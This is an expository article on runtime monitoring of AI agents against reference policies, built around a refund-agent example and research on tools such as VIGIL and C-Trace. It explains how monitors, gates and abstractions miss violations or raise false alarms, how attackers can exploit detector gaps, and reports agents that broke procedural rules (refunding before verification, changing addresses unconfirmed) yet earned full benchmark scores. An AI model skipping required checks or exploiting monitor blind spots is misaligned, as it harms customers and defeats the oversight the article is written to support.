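# Runtime conformance monitoring of AI agents against abstract reference policies

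## What a conformance monitor observes, compares and reports

In runtime conformance monitoring, a program called the monitor follows a computer system as it runs, or reads its log afterwards, and compares the recorded steps with a simpler description of how the system should behave. The method belongs to runtime verification, which *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines as the branch of computer science that develops techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. The field took its name from a workshop that began in 2001. Other communities had already been doing much the same thing under other names (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, *Introduction to Runtime Verification*).

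Most of that work concerned conventional software and hardware. An AI agent is a newer kind of system, built around a large language model, a program that generates text from the text it is given. The developer supplies a system prompt (standing instructions, including the rules of the job) and a list of tools with the arguments that each one accepts. When a user makes a request, the model produces either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to fetch an order from a database. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the job ends. The model picks each call as it goes instead of following a sequence written in advance, and the same request may lead to a different sequence on another run.

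### A refund agent and its policy

An agent handles refunds for an online shop. Its four relevant steps are looking up the order (L), verifying the customer (V), paying the refund (R) and notifying the customer (N). The shop's policy requires L and V first, in either order, then R once, then N. A typical good run is L V R N.

Each letter stands for an event, which is one recorded step of a run, such as a tool call with its arguments. Bartocci and colleagues use "event" for any observation about a system, and call the set of observable events of interest the alphabet. Somebody has to decide which events are of interest. The refund agent also writes sentences, reads tool results and may search the help pages, but none of that appears in the four letters. The abstraction function maps the full detail of what the agent did to these letters.

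A trace is the sequence of events from one run, complete or so far. The reference policy is the simplified description of correct behaviour that the monitor holds the trace up against. It can take the form of rules, of an automaton (a machine with a limited number of states that reads events one at a time), of an executable model or of an example run. Whatever the form, it sorts traces into those it allows and those it does not. Bartocci and colleagues separate the two layers here: a property is a set of traces, while a specification is the text that describes the set. Several specifications can describe one property, and a specification in English may leave it unclear which property its writer meant. Read strictly, the shop's policy describes a set with two members:

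$$T(P) = \{\, L\,V\,R\,N,\;\; V\,L\,R\,N \,\}$$

A policy P allows a set of traces T(P). The basic question of runtime verification is whether the observed trace w is in that set ($w \in T(P)$). Theorists call this the word problem because they treat a trace as a word and a set of traces as a language.

In Leucker and Schallhart's general definition, a monitor is a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. The verdict can be conforming, violating or not yet decided, since a run in progress may still turn out to conform to the policy or violate it. Monitoring is online when the monitor works during the run and offline when it works on a stored log. A conformance relation defines exactly when a trace counts as fitting the policy, and membership in T(P) is the simplest such relation.

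### Five runs to judge

The following runs all come from the refund agent. The third column gives the judgement of someone who knows what the shop wanted.

| Run | Trace | Keeps to the intended policy? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | V L R N | Yes | L and V may come in either order |
| B | L R V N | No | The refund went out before the agent verified the customer |
| C | L V R | No, if the run ended there | The customer never got a notification |
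| D | L V S R N | Yes | S is a harmless search |
| E | L V R R N | No | The agent paid the refund twice |

The two-member set does not contain D, so a monitor that applied the set literally would raise an alarm. But the shop never meant to forbid searching; the policy's writer just did not think about searches. The alarm would therefore be a false alarm, meaning an alarm on a run that kept to the intended policy.

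The opposite error is a missed violation, in which a run breaks the intended policy without raising an alarm. Trying to remove the false alarm on D can easily introduce one. Suppose the shop loosens the check to require only that L, V, R and N each occur somewhere in the trace. D now passes, as it should, and C still fails, but B and E, the two runs in which money left the shop improperly, also pass.

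### Why a correct final result is not enough

In Run B, the shop refunded the order, the customer turned out to be genuine, and the notification went out. The database ends in the same state as after L V R N, so someone who inspected only that final state could not tell the two runs apart. If the customer had been an impostor, V would have failed one step too late to stop the refund.

Agent benchmarks that score outcomes can miss rule violations along the way. τ²-bench, one of the best known, puts agents through simulated customer-service conversations and scores them mainly on the final state of a database and on what they told the customer. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet served an airline customer who suspected duplicates among her seven reservations. The agent found the conflicts and cancelled the two bookings she named,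 and the benchmark gave it a perfect score. The paper's tool, AgentPex, extracts rules from the agent's instructions and uses a language model to judge the trace against them. It found four messages in which the agent both addressed the customer and called a tool, which the rules forbid. It also penalized the agent for not re-checking the reservations after the cancellation. These faults are mild, and it is arguable whether skipping the re-check broke any of the airline's rules, because that step came from a plan AgentPex itself had predicted for the task.

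*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports cases closer to run B. In the retail part of τ²-bench, three runs made their database changes in the reverse of the required order and still earned full reward because the final state matched the expected one. In two other full-reward runs, the agent changed an address without first getting the customer's confirmation. None of the benchmark's written checks for retail tests whether authentication happened at the right point, a requirement equivalent to the refund agent's V-before-R rule.

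How often this happens is much less certain. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the earlier τ-bench and classed 27% to 78% of the reported successes as corrupt, meaning that the agent completed the task but violated some requirement on the way. These figures call for caution because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents judged. They also count violations in what agents said, such as misstating a policy or inventing a price, as well as in what they did, so a monitor that saw only tool calls would catch at most some of them.

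In *AgentEval* (2026), by contrast, none of a small set of 30 complete runs reached its goal through a demonstrated violation. A check of the goal alone and a check of the full contract passed the same 23 runs. The goal check failed the other seven, while the full check failed two of them and left five as unknown. The gap between reaching the goal and following the procedure is real, but its size seems to depend heavily on the task, the agent and what the assessor counts as a violation.

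### Testing and model checking

Testing is an older way to check whether a system behaves correctly, using inputs that somebody chooses. The shop's developers might script fifty customers, run the agent on each and compare its behaviour with what they expected. A monitor takes whatever inputs arrive, so some authors describe runtime verification as passive testing, and Leucker and Schallhart add that a monitor built into the finished product amounts to "testing forever".

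The distinction matters more for agents than for most software, since the same input does not guarantee the same result. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 completed 92% of the retail tasks in at least one of four attempts, but only 58% in all four. A passed test is therefore weak evidence that the agent will complete the same task next time.

Model checking goes to the other extreme and examines every possible run. It starts from a model M of the system and asks whether all of M's traces are allowed:

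$$T(M) \subseteq T(P)$$

Showing that all of a system's possible traces conform establishes far more than showing that a single trace does, but it takes far more computation. Leucker and Schallhart compare the two problems for nondeterministic finite automata, which may have several possible next states for the same event. Deciding whether such an automaton accepts a given trace is NLOGSPACE-complete, which means it needs very little memory. Deciding whether all of one automaton's traces lie within another's is PSPACE-complete, a class that includes much harder problems. In practice, the difficulty is state explosion, where the number of states to examine grows beyond what any computer can hold.

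The larger obstacle with an agent is M itself. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) sorts systems by how much their model reveals. They range from white-box systems, whose model accurately reflects the implementation, to black-box systems, which have no reliable model and leave an observer with only their executions. An agent that runs on a large language model sits at or near the black-box end. Developers can describe its tools precisely, and although they have no compact account of which call the language model will choose next, a monitor does not need one.

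A conforming verdict covers only the run that the monitor observed. If the agent skips verification for one customer in ten thousand, the monitor will have nothing to report until that customer appears. Model checking has a different weakness, because its verdict applies to the model and the real system may behave a little differently. Leucker and Schallhart therefore treat the two as complementary, with the monitor checking that the actual execution keeps the properties proved for the model.

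### A stated property or a model that runs alongside

"No R before V" and "exactly one R" are both properties. Each restricts which traces are acceptable without specifying how to handle a refund. A shop can add such rules one at a time and leave everything else open.

Alternatively, the reference can be an executable model that performs the same task as the system. Chupilko and Kamkin (2013) developed this approach for checking hardware designs in *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models*. Hardware companies often already have a working software model and would rather reuse it than write a second description in a formal language. The system and the model run in parallel on the same inputs, and the monitor matches their output streams. The monitor doesn't need access to the internals of either, as long as their interfaces are similar.

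The paper's central difficulty is that the model is usually more abstract than the system, in both behaviour and timing, so the system does not necessarily have to produce the same outputs in the same order. A small reference program for refunds might always look up the order first and so emit L V R N. When the real agent produces V L R N, as in run A, a letter-by-letter comparison fails at the first event even though nothing is wrong. Someone has to specify for the monitor beforehand which features of the model's output are requirements and which merely result from how the programmer wrote the model.

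A mismatch can also mean that the reference is wrong. In *CoMA*, Arcaini, Gargantini and Riccobene (2012) describe a tool that checks Java programs against executable models called abstract state machines. They present it as a way to recognise incorrect specifications as well as undesirable program behaviour.

It is harder to give a conversational agent and its reference model the same inputs than it is with circuits, because a customer's second message depends on what the agent said first. If the reference model would have asked a different question, it still receives the customer's answer to the agent's question. Checking a stated property avoids this problem because the property applies to whatever conversation took place.

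### Watching and blocking

In runtime verification, a monitor detects violations but does not ordinarily repair or interrupt a run. Bartocci and colleagues list enforcement as a separate activity. They also warn that the field has no agreed vocabulary.

In computer security, a reference monitor is a gate that every action must pass. The idea dates from the early 1970s. "Reference" here means a program's attempt to use something, such as a file or device, whereas in "reference policy" it means a standard of comparison. The designers wanted the gate to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, has an entry for the *general reference monitor concept*, which extends the term to an abstract model of the properties that any mechanism for enforcing constraints must have.

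Security researchers now put such gates in front of agents. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes how they work. When the agent issues a tool call, the gate suspends it before it takes effect, computes the state it would lead to, and checks whether the policy permits that state. If so, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the gate discards the projected state and sends an explanation to the agent, which can try something else.

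In run B, a gate with the V-before-R rule stops the refund, whereas a monitor that only observes raises its alarm after R is in the trace and the money has been paid. The gate would also stop the second refund in run E. It cannot prevent the fault in run C, a missing notification, because there is no call to intercept.

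## Turning an agent's actions into events, and the errors this causes

Run D in the refund example raised a false alarm because the trace recorded the agent's search as an S. The shop can fix this by leaving searches out of the trace. Run D then reads L V R N and passes, while run B still fails because its refund comes before verification. The abstraction function's job is to leave things out, which can remove false alarms but can also hide violations.

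In full detail, a run is a sequence of steps $x_1 x_2 \dots x_n$ from the set X of all possible steps. The usual abstraction function works through them one at a time. A function $a$ turns each step either into an event from the policy's alphabet $\Sigma$ or into the empty symbol $\varepsilon$, and the empty symbols then drop out:

$$a : X \to \Sigma \cup \{\varepsilon\}, \qquad \alpha(x_1 \dots x_n) = a(x_1)\,a(x_2)\cdots a(x_n) \ \text{ with every } \varepsilon \text{ removed}$$

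For the shop, $a$ maps a search to $\varepsilon$ and a call to the refund tool to R. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) splits $a$ into two stages. A projection selects the fields that a particular monitor may receive, and a second function turns those fields into the monitor's input. The split is useful when several monitors watch one agent, since a monitor that only checks the order of approvals does not need customers' bank details.

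### One refund call in full

Suppose the agent refunds a customer for a faulty kettle. The table shows what happened in that step and how much of it the letter R records.

| Detail | Value in this call | What R keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `issue_refund` | The kind of action |
| Time | 14:02:11 | Its position among the other letters |
| Order number | 7731 | Nothing |
| Amount | €84.00 | Nothing |
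| Payee account | The account ending in 2210 | Nothing |
| Purpose | Return of faulty goods | Nothing |
| Free text | "I'm sending the €84 back to you now." | Nothing |
| Result | Success, with a payment reference | Nothing |
| Side effect | The payment service e-mails a receipt by itself | Nothing, because the agent's log never had it |

Whether an omission matters depends on the policy. The shop's original policy doesn't mention amounts, so omitting them from events causes no errors. But omitting whether a call succeeded is more serious, because if a refund call fails and the agent tries again, the trace is L V R R N, the same as in run E, where the agent paid twice. A monitor that enforces "exactly one R" therefore raises an alarm on the harmless retry.

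Details are often lost in logging, before anyone designs an abstraction function. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, recommend logging the name of each tool that runs. They make the tool's arguments and result opt-in, warning that both may contain sensitive information. A shop that logged only the recommended fields would have a record that `issue_refund` ran, but not of who the payee was.

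Monitors for agents usually record more than a letter for each event. *AgentLTL* (2026) records the name, arguments, result and position of every call. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) also records a time, an actor and a set of semantic labels for each event. Its recorder sits between the part of the agent that plans and the software that executes the calls, so that an attacker who takes over the planning cannot falsify the trace. For the same reason, Ferrando does not accept model output as evidence that somebody approved an action.

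The abstraction function also has to recognise the same action in different forms. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can read a file through a shell command, a dedicated tool or one field of a larger request. VIGIL maps all of these to a single event with an action, named arguments, a status (success or error) and a limited portion of the output. It does this using a catalogue of common commands and by analysing the source code of scripts. If the refund agent could also reach the payment service through a shell command, an abstraction function that only recognised `issue_refund` would map that payment to $\varepsilon$, and the trace would contain no R for it.

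In tests on 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. These rates cover the whole system, including policies that a language model drafted, so they do not isolate the errors caused by turning actions into events.

Some effects never reach the recorder. VIGIL assumes a complete record of tool calls, and Li and colleagues state that it does not cover computation inside an opaque script. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) defines the trace more broadly, to include both the agent's own calls and the system effects that scripts launch. A monitor typically treats anything absent from the trace as not having happened, a behaviour that *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes in standard monitors. At the shop, if the payment service's automatic receipt counts as notifying the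 customer, a run without an N may comply with the policy and still raise an alarm.

### Two refunds with the same trace

Suppose the shop adds a rule that refunds must go back to the account that paid for the order. In run F, the agent refunds €84 to that account. Run G is identical except that the refund goes to a different account, which the customer typed into the chat. F conforms and G violates the rule, but both produce the trace L V R N.

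A monitor that reads only this trace can't be right about both F and G, because it gets the same input for each and so gives the same verdict. If the verdict is "conforming", the monitor misses the violation in G, and if it is "violating", the monitor raises a false alarm on F. Returning "not yet decided" avoids both errors, but it leaves both runs undecided even after they have ended.

To state this generally, let H be the set of all runs that can occur in the deployment. Let $b(r)$ be the correct verdict on run r under the intended policy, and let m be a monitor, which assigns a verdict to each trace. The monitor is free of errors if $m(\alpha(r)) = b(r)$ for every run in H. Ferrando proves that such a monitor exists if and only if

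$$\alpha(r) = \alpha(r') \;\Rightarrow\; b(r) = b(r') \qquad \text{for all } r, r' \in H.$$

In words, the policy must give the same verdict for all runs that share a trace. The condition is necessary because the argument about F and G applies to any two runs with the same trace and different correct verdicts. It is also sufficient. If it holds, then for any trace w that a run in H can produce, all runs in H with that trace have the same correct verdict. Let m(w) be that verdict, so that m is never wrong. This proves that an error-free monitor exists but gives no practical way to build one.

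The limit is the same for any monitor that reads the log L V R N, whether it is a large language model or a ten-line script. Randomizing the alarm does not help either. If a monitor raises an alarm on this trace with probability q, it raises a false alarm on F with probability q and misses G with probability 1 − q, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

One can also count the errors that no monitor could avoid. Suppose 1,000 runs produce the trace L V R N, and three of them send the money to the wrong account. A monitor that passes the trace makes three errors, while one that raises an alarm makes 997. For any trace, the minimum number of errors is the number of correct runs or incorrect runs that produce it, whichever is smaller. The shop makes the fewest errors by passing this trace, but it may prefer some false alarms if a stolen refund is expensive enough.

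### Repairing the abstraction

The shop can split R into two events, one for a refund to the original account and one for a refund to any other. F and G then have different traces. The monitor needs only a yes-or-no answer from code that the shop trusts, not the account number. That code has to compare the payee with the account in the result of the earlier lookup, so it needs some memory of the run. If its answer is wrong, the monitor will check the wrong event.

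Alternatively, the shop can change H. If the refund tool has no payee argument and always pays the original account, run G cannot happen, and L V R N is enough again. Whether the condition holds depends on the abstraction, the policy and the set of possible runs, so a log that is adequate for one deployment may be inadequate for another with the same rules but more flexible tools.

*Sound and Complete Runtime Security Monitor for Application Software* (2016) gives a similarly conditional guarantee. It proves that a monitor that compares a program with an executable specification detects every deviation and never raises a false alarm, provided the user establishes the proof's assumptions. Establishing them is the main difficulty when the program is an AI agent.

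Ferrando also shows merged runs causing errors in working software. In his experiment, an agent could send a report about an incident only after approval for that same incident. The scripted test included six unsafe requests to report and two safe ones. When every event included the incident's identifier, the monitors blocked all the unsafe requests and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando erased the identifier, approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B looked the same as an approval and a report for A alone, and one unsafe report went out. When he instead withheld the events from the part of the system that recorded approvals, the monitors blocked both safe reports. Eight requests are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that an incomplete view can make monitors allow unsafe actions or block safe ones, even when the rules stay the same.

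Discarding events can also distort rules about recency. One of Ferrando's rules requires approval within the last six steps, counted in the trace that the monitor receives. If routine diagnostic steps are later dropped from the trace, fewer steps separate an old approval from the action it is supposed to authorise, and the approval may wrongly count as recent. The shop would have the same problem if it required verification within the few steps before each refund and then filtered out searches.

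### C-Trace: events with labels

Ordinary code can recognise a refund from the name of the tool. Other policies depend on facts that aren't recorded in any field, such as whether a message reveals someone's address. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) address this harder case with C-Trace, a system that checks agents against part of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They describe their main contribution as the way C-Trace turns a conversation into labelled events, since the checking relies on existing tools.

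C-Trace has six kinds of event: a user message, an assistant message, a tool call, a tool's return value, a consent and a request for erasure. Each event $e$ has two sets of labels. $C(e)$ contains the categories of personal data in the event, such as an email address, date of birth or government ID. $\Pi(e)$ contains the purposes the event serves, such as support or marketing. An extractor program finds the categories by searching the text and the tool arguments. Most purposes come from a list in the policy that assigns each tool to a purpose, and the rest are stated in the user's request.

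One of the test agents, Shopper, is an online shopping assistant much like the refund agent. Its policy assigns the tool `refund_item` to the purpose "support" and allows support calls to use an email address and an order number. C-Trace therefore represents a refund as a tool call with the categories {email, order number} and the purpose {support}.

Four rules then apply to the labelled trace. The consent rule requires earlier consent for every purpose, except those in a set LegInt, for which the company can claim a legitimate interest without asking:

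$$P_1:\ \forall i,\ c \in C(e_i),\ \pi \in \Pi(e_i):\ \text{processes}(e_i,c) \wedge \pi \notin \text{LegInt} \Rightarrow \exists j<i:\ e_j = \text{Consent}(\cdot,\pi,\top)$$

If a user writes that she agreed to marketing yesterday, her message does not satisfy the rule. Only the application's own mechanism for recording consent, such as an opt-in form, can produce a consent event.

The purpose rule requires every purpose to belong to the set D of purposes that the policy declares, so Shopper may not export an address to an undeclared analytics service:

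$$P_2:\ \forall i,\ \pi \in \Pi(e_i):\ \pi \in D$$

The data minimisation rule allows a tool call to carry only the categories that at least one of its purposes needs. A support call with a date of birth breaks it:

$$P_3:\ \forall i:\ e_i = \text{ToolCall}(\cdot) \Rightarrow C(e_i) \subseteq \bigcup_{\pi \in \Pi(e_i)} \text{necessary}(\pi)$$

Finally, once a person s has asked for erasure, no later event may disclose that person's identifier:

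$$P_4:\ \forall i,j:\ e_i = \text{Erasure}(\cdot,s) \wedge j>i \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{discloses}(e_j,s)$$

These labels would not separate F from G either. Both refunds have the same categories and purpose, so the consent, purpose and minimisation rules give the same result for both. C-Trace does not need to separate them, because none of its rules concerns who should receive a refund.

C-Trace labels each event, checks it against the rules, and then forwards it, removes the offending data, or blocks it. Blocked events stay in an audit log but not in the trace that the agent and later checks use. Checking the rules took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes.

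### Results with perfect labels

Kahani and colleagues tested four agents. Shopper and Airline came from OpenAI's published examples, and MedAgent followed a Stanford benchmark for clinical agents. The team wrote the fourth, a bank-onboarding agent called FinAssist. Shopper and Airline rely on consent as the legal basis for using personal data, MedAgent relies on explicit consent to the use of health data, and FinAssist relies on a bank's legal duty to identify its customers.

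Each agent faced 400 hostile dialogues, divided equally among four kinds of attack, one for each rule. Half of these dialogues came from a program that rewrote a handful of seed requests. The other half opened with a prompt copied from a public collection of attacks, followed by a turn that named the tool to use. Each agent also had 100 harmless dialogues, and in half of these the user volunteered sensitive information that might trigger a false alarm.

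The comparison included runs with no monitor, with a keyword filter that blocks tool calls with sensitive categories, and with Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal data. The table shows the published results averaged over the four agents.

| Defence | Consent attacks that passed | Purpose attacks that passed | Over-collection attacks that passed | Post-erasure attacks that passed | False alarms |
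|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 77% | 43% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 78% | 49% | 0% | 41% | 32% |
| Presidio | 78% | 55% | 18% | 41% | 2% |
| C-Trace, exact labels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The keyword filter and Presidio do well against over-collection, because a single call is enough to show the violation, but they hardly affect consent and erasure attacks, because an email to a customer looks the same whether or not she agreed to it. Most of the keyword filter's false alarms are on FinAssist, where it blocked 98% to 100% of harmless dialogues because a bank has a legitimate reason to ask for identity documents. The rest are on MedAgent, where it blocked 56% of the harmless dialogues in which the user volunteered sensitive information. A fourth baseline, which blocked each event at random with probability one half, stopped between 72% and 88% of harmless dialogues.

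Kahani and colleagues also switched off C-Trace's rules one at a time. Without the consent rule, consent attacks succeeded every time on Shopper and FinAssist and 68% of the time on Airline, but never on MedAgent, where another rule caught the same calls. Without the minimisation rule, 41% to 90% of over-collection attacks succeeded. Without the erasure rule, 28% to 47% of erasure attacks succeeded on three agents and none did on FinAssist. Removing the purpose rule had the least effect. At most 19% of purpose attacks succeeded, because the consent rule usually caught them too.

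The row of zeros confirms only that C-Trace applies its rules properly. To decide whether an attack had succeeded, Kahani and colleagues used an oracle, a separate program that read the trace and the policy. The oracle never ran C-Trace's rules, but it checked nearly the same conditions, such as whether a marketing call had gone ahead without an earlier consent event. With exact labels, the correct answer is therefore a function of the same trace that the monitor reads, and the condition for an error-free monitor holds by design. Kahani and colleagues themselves write that C-Trace detects every violation "by construction" in this setting. The zeros would be the same if both C-Trace and the oracle relied on a wrong label.

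Kahani and colleagues also checked their code by writing the policy in three languages and comparing the verdicts. The main Python version agreed with a temporal-logic monitor on all 400 traces and with a version in Rego, a language for access policies, on all 720. This is good evidence that the logic is consistent. But all three versions started from traces that were already labeled, so the comparison could not detect wrong labels.

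A more independent check used a language model to judge the conversations against the text of the GDPR. The oracle had counted 1,033 violations by the unmonitored agents in 1,600 hostile dialogues, and the judge reviewed 251 of them. It also classed 88% of these as violations, including 100% for erasure, 99% for minimisation and 91% for purpose, but only 71% for consent. Kahani and colleagues attribute the lower figure to real ambiguity about when reusing a support channel requires consent. That seems plausible, but it also means that a good share of the consent violations that C-Trace blocks would be false alarms under another reasonable reading of the law. The judge was GPT-4o mini, the same small model that ran the agents, so its judgments are weak evidence of what the law requires.

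The choice of agent also limits the results. Kahani and colleagues set the agent to carry out requests without refusing, which is sensible for testing a monitor because otherwise the agent's own caution would account for some of the protection. But this makes the first row of the table a poor guide to how often a deployed agent would break the rules. The monitor raised no false alarms in 400 harmless dialogues, but even if those dialogues were a fair sample of real traffic, that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%. When violations are rare, false alarms at that rate can still far outnumber genuine ones.

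### What happens when the labels are wrong

C-Trace's extractor uses text patterns in place of a full detector of personal data, so Kahani and colleagues simulated its mistakes. In one test, they deleted each category label from the monitor's input with a fixed probability but gave the oracle the correct labels. They counted only dialogues in which the unmonitored agent committed a violation, so the results are the monitor's miss rates. In another test, they added spurious categories to harmless dialogues and counted the false alarms. The ranges below run from the best to the worst of the four agents.

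| Noise rate | Consent attacks missed | Purpose attacks missed | Over-collection attacks missed | Post-erasure attacks missed | False alarms from spurious categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5–10% | 0% | 2–3% | 0–12% | 0–16% |
| 25% | 12–28% | 0% | 8–24% | 12–33% | 0–24% |
| 50% | 37–53% | 0% | 20–45% | 16–60% | 0–54% |

The formulas explain much of this pattern. The consent rule applies to each data category in an event, so a violating call escapes only if the extractor drops every category. This happens with probability $p$ for a call with one category and $p^k$ for a call with $k$ categories. Shopper's marketing calls need only an email address, and their consent miss rates are not far from $p$. An over-collection attack that asks for both a date of birth and a government ID is harder to miss, because either label is enough to catch it.

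The purpose rule stays at 0% because the noise affected only data categories, and the rule's formula contains none. The experiment did not include mistakes in detecting purposes. C-Trace takes some purposes from the user's own words, which a program could misread as easily as it misses an address.

FinAssist had no false alarms at any noise level, most likely because its policy is broad. A spurious category causes a false alarm mainly through the minimisation rule, which it breaks only if the purpose does not allow that category. FinAssist's identity checks allow an address, date of birth, email address and government ID. MedAgent's treatment purpose also allows four categories, yet MedAgent's false alarms reached 34%, so the number of permitted categories cannot be the whole explanation. Which categories the noise added probably matters more, since FinAssist permits addresses and government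 IDs and MedAgent does not. The broad policy did not prevent missed violations, and at 50% noise FinAssist had the highest miss rate of the four agents for all three kinds of attack that the noise affected.

Tests of actual detectors suggest that the 10% drop-out rate Kahani and colleagues call realistic is optimistic, at least on difficult text. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on synthetic records in 25 languages. For the most sensitive categories, Presidio found 7% of the items, GPT-4.1 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 77%. The best of these has a drop-out rate of 23% in C-Trace's terms. The comparison is rough, since the benchmark covers 51 types of data and is deliberately hard, whereas a shop might need to recognise five types in one language.

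Adding categories that aren't there is just as common a fault. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), two versions of Presidio found 75% and 78% of the personal data in tutoring sessions, but only about a quarter of what they flagged was personal data, because they mistook mathematical notation for identifiers. Refund conversations are also full of numbers, so an extractor could confuse order numbers with account numbers.

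Real mistakes are also probably worse than the simulated ones. C-Trace's noise affected each label independently, so a category dropped from one event could still survive in the next, whereas a real detector tends to fail on the same form of data every time. In tests by Vats and colleagues, Presidio found 23% of complete identifiers but only 2% of partial ones, such as the last four digits of a number. An attacker who discovers such a gap can use it repeatedly, and having several labels offers no protection if they all fail together.

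The correct label is not always clear. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, used a language model to relabel a large public benchmark according to detailed written definitions. In five categories, 59% to 86% of the positive examples were positive only under the old labels. One example was a reminder to bring "your YV9022888", which the benchmark had labelled as a passport number although the sentence did not mention a passport. Two other language models agreed with the new labels in about 70% of a sample of these disagreements. An extractor's measured drop-out rate can therefore depend heavily on how the category is defined.

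Kahani and colleagues recommend an extractor that misses little and a monitor that blocks an action when its category is uncertain. This requires an extractor that can mark a category as uncertain. *VEPA* (2026) uses a language model to condense a whole run into one structured event, with instructions to write "unknown" where evidence is lacking and never to assume consent or authorisation without it. But blocking on every unknown can also stop legitimate work, as the keyword filter did with nearly all of FinAssist's legitimate business.

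Another option is to have a second monitor check the same step using different information. In another of Ferrando's experiments, one monitor checked the order of approvals and relied on a yes-or-no label for whether a report contained a secret. A second monitor read the report itself. The test had 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe, and in one of the six the label wrongly marked a secret report as safe. Each monitor alone let two unsafe calls through, but together they blocked all six without blocking any safe calls. However, the second monitor searched only for one fixed string, so a secret in any other form would have passed both monitors if the label was also wrong.

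## Where the reference policy comes from

Even when a trace is labelled perfectly, the policy it is compared with can be wrong. The shop's instruction (L and V first, in either order, then R once, then N) doesn't specify what else the agent may do. Whoever turns the instruction into a policy that a program can check has to decide this, and the decision depends partly on the form they choose for the policy.

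### Four forms of the refund policy

A finite automaton lists states and the events that lead from one to the next. The refund policy needs six states. A dash marks an event that the state does not permit.

| State | L | V | R | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Order found | Customer verified | – | – |
| Order found | – | Ready | – | – |
| Customer verified | Ready | – | – | – |
| Ready | – | – | Paid | – |
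| Paid | – | – | – | Finished |
| Finished | – | – | – | – |

Run B (L R V N) reaches "Order found", where the entry for R is a dash. Run E also reaches a dash at its second R. Run C stops in "Paid", but a run may only stop in "Finished". The table has no column for searches, so the automaton's writer must decide whether an unlisted event is an error or leaves the state unchanged.

Temporal logic describes order with operators such as □ ("at every event"), ◇⁻ ("at some earlier event") and ◇⁺ ("at some later event"). AgentLTL's rules belong to this family. One formula for the shop's policy is

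$$\Box(R \Rightarrow \Diamond^- L)\ \wedge\ \Box(R \Rightarrow \Diamond^- V)\ \wedge\ \Box(R \Rightarrow \neg\Diamond^- R)\ \wedge\ \Box(R \Rightarrow \Diamond^+ N).$$

Every part of the formula applies only if there is a refund. If the agent looks up the order, verifies the customer and then declines to issue a refund, the trace L V satisfies the formula, but the automaton rejects the trace because it ends too early.

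Declarative constraints split such a formula into separate rules, such as "V comes before R" and "N follows R". Anything that no rule forbids is allowed. Run D (L V S R N) passes because none of the four rules restricts searches. Adding the rule $\Box(L \vee V \vee R \vee N)$ would forbid every unlisted event, so run D would fail.

If the reference is an executable model or an example run, any event it does not include is suspect. Suppose the reference for this order is L V R N. The third event of run D is S instead of R, so a strict comparison raises a false alarm.

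That strictness can be useful. In run J, the agent changes the customer's email address between verification and refund, although nobody asked it to. J satisfies the four constraints because none of them covers email addresses. The strict comparison catches J for the same reason it wrongly rejects D.

### Policies that forbid too much or too little

A policy is over-specified if it forbids acceptable behaviour and under-specified if it allows unacceptable behaviour. Let I be the set of traces that the shop would accept, assuming that the events record enough detail to tell good runs from bad ones. Then

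$$I \setminus T(P) \neq \varnothing \ \text{(over-specified)}, \qquad T(P) \setminus I \neq \varnothing \ \text{(under-specified)}.$$

A run whose trace is in the first difference causes a false alarm, and a run whose trace is in the second is a missed violation. The automaton is over-specified because it rejects a properly declined refund. The four constraints are under-specified because they allow J. One policy can have both faults, since it can be too strict about searches and still let an agent change email addresses.

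### VIGIL's policy language

An operator can write rules by hand in the language of VIGIL, the monitor that maps different forms of the same action to one event. The language has six preset rule forms, shown here with examples the shop might write.

| Form | Meaning | Possible rule for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | The event never happens | The agent never deletes an account |
| Precedence | The event happens only after another | No refund before verification |
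| Response | Another event must follow at some point | A notification follows every refund |
| Bounded response | Another event must follow within a set number of events | The notification comes within three events |
| Resolution | Only the latest version needs the follow-up | A manager approves the last draft of a refund letter |
| Until | After a trigger, something is forbidden until a third event | After a failed verification, no refund until one succeeds |

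Each rule picks out events by their action, arguments, status or output. If the shop counts only refunds with the status "success", a failed call and its retry don't count as two payments. Rules can also use a variable to link events, for example to require that the order number in a refund call match the one in an earlier lookup. For other rules, the language allows "always" followed by a combination of simpler conditions. "At most one successful refund" becomes $\Box\neg(R \wedge \Diamond^- R)$, where $R$ is a successful refund and $\Diamond^-$ means "at some earlier point".

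Because a trace is finite, VIGIL can expand each rule into one condition per event. The rule that V must precede R becomes

$$\bigwedge_{e}\Big(R(e) \Rightarrow \bigvee_{e' \prec e} V(e')\Big),$$

which means that for every event e that is a refund, some earlier event e′ is a verification. In run B, the refund is the second event and the only earlier event is the lookup. The condition on the refund therefore requires the lookup to be a verification, which is false.

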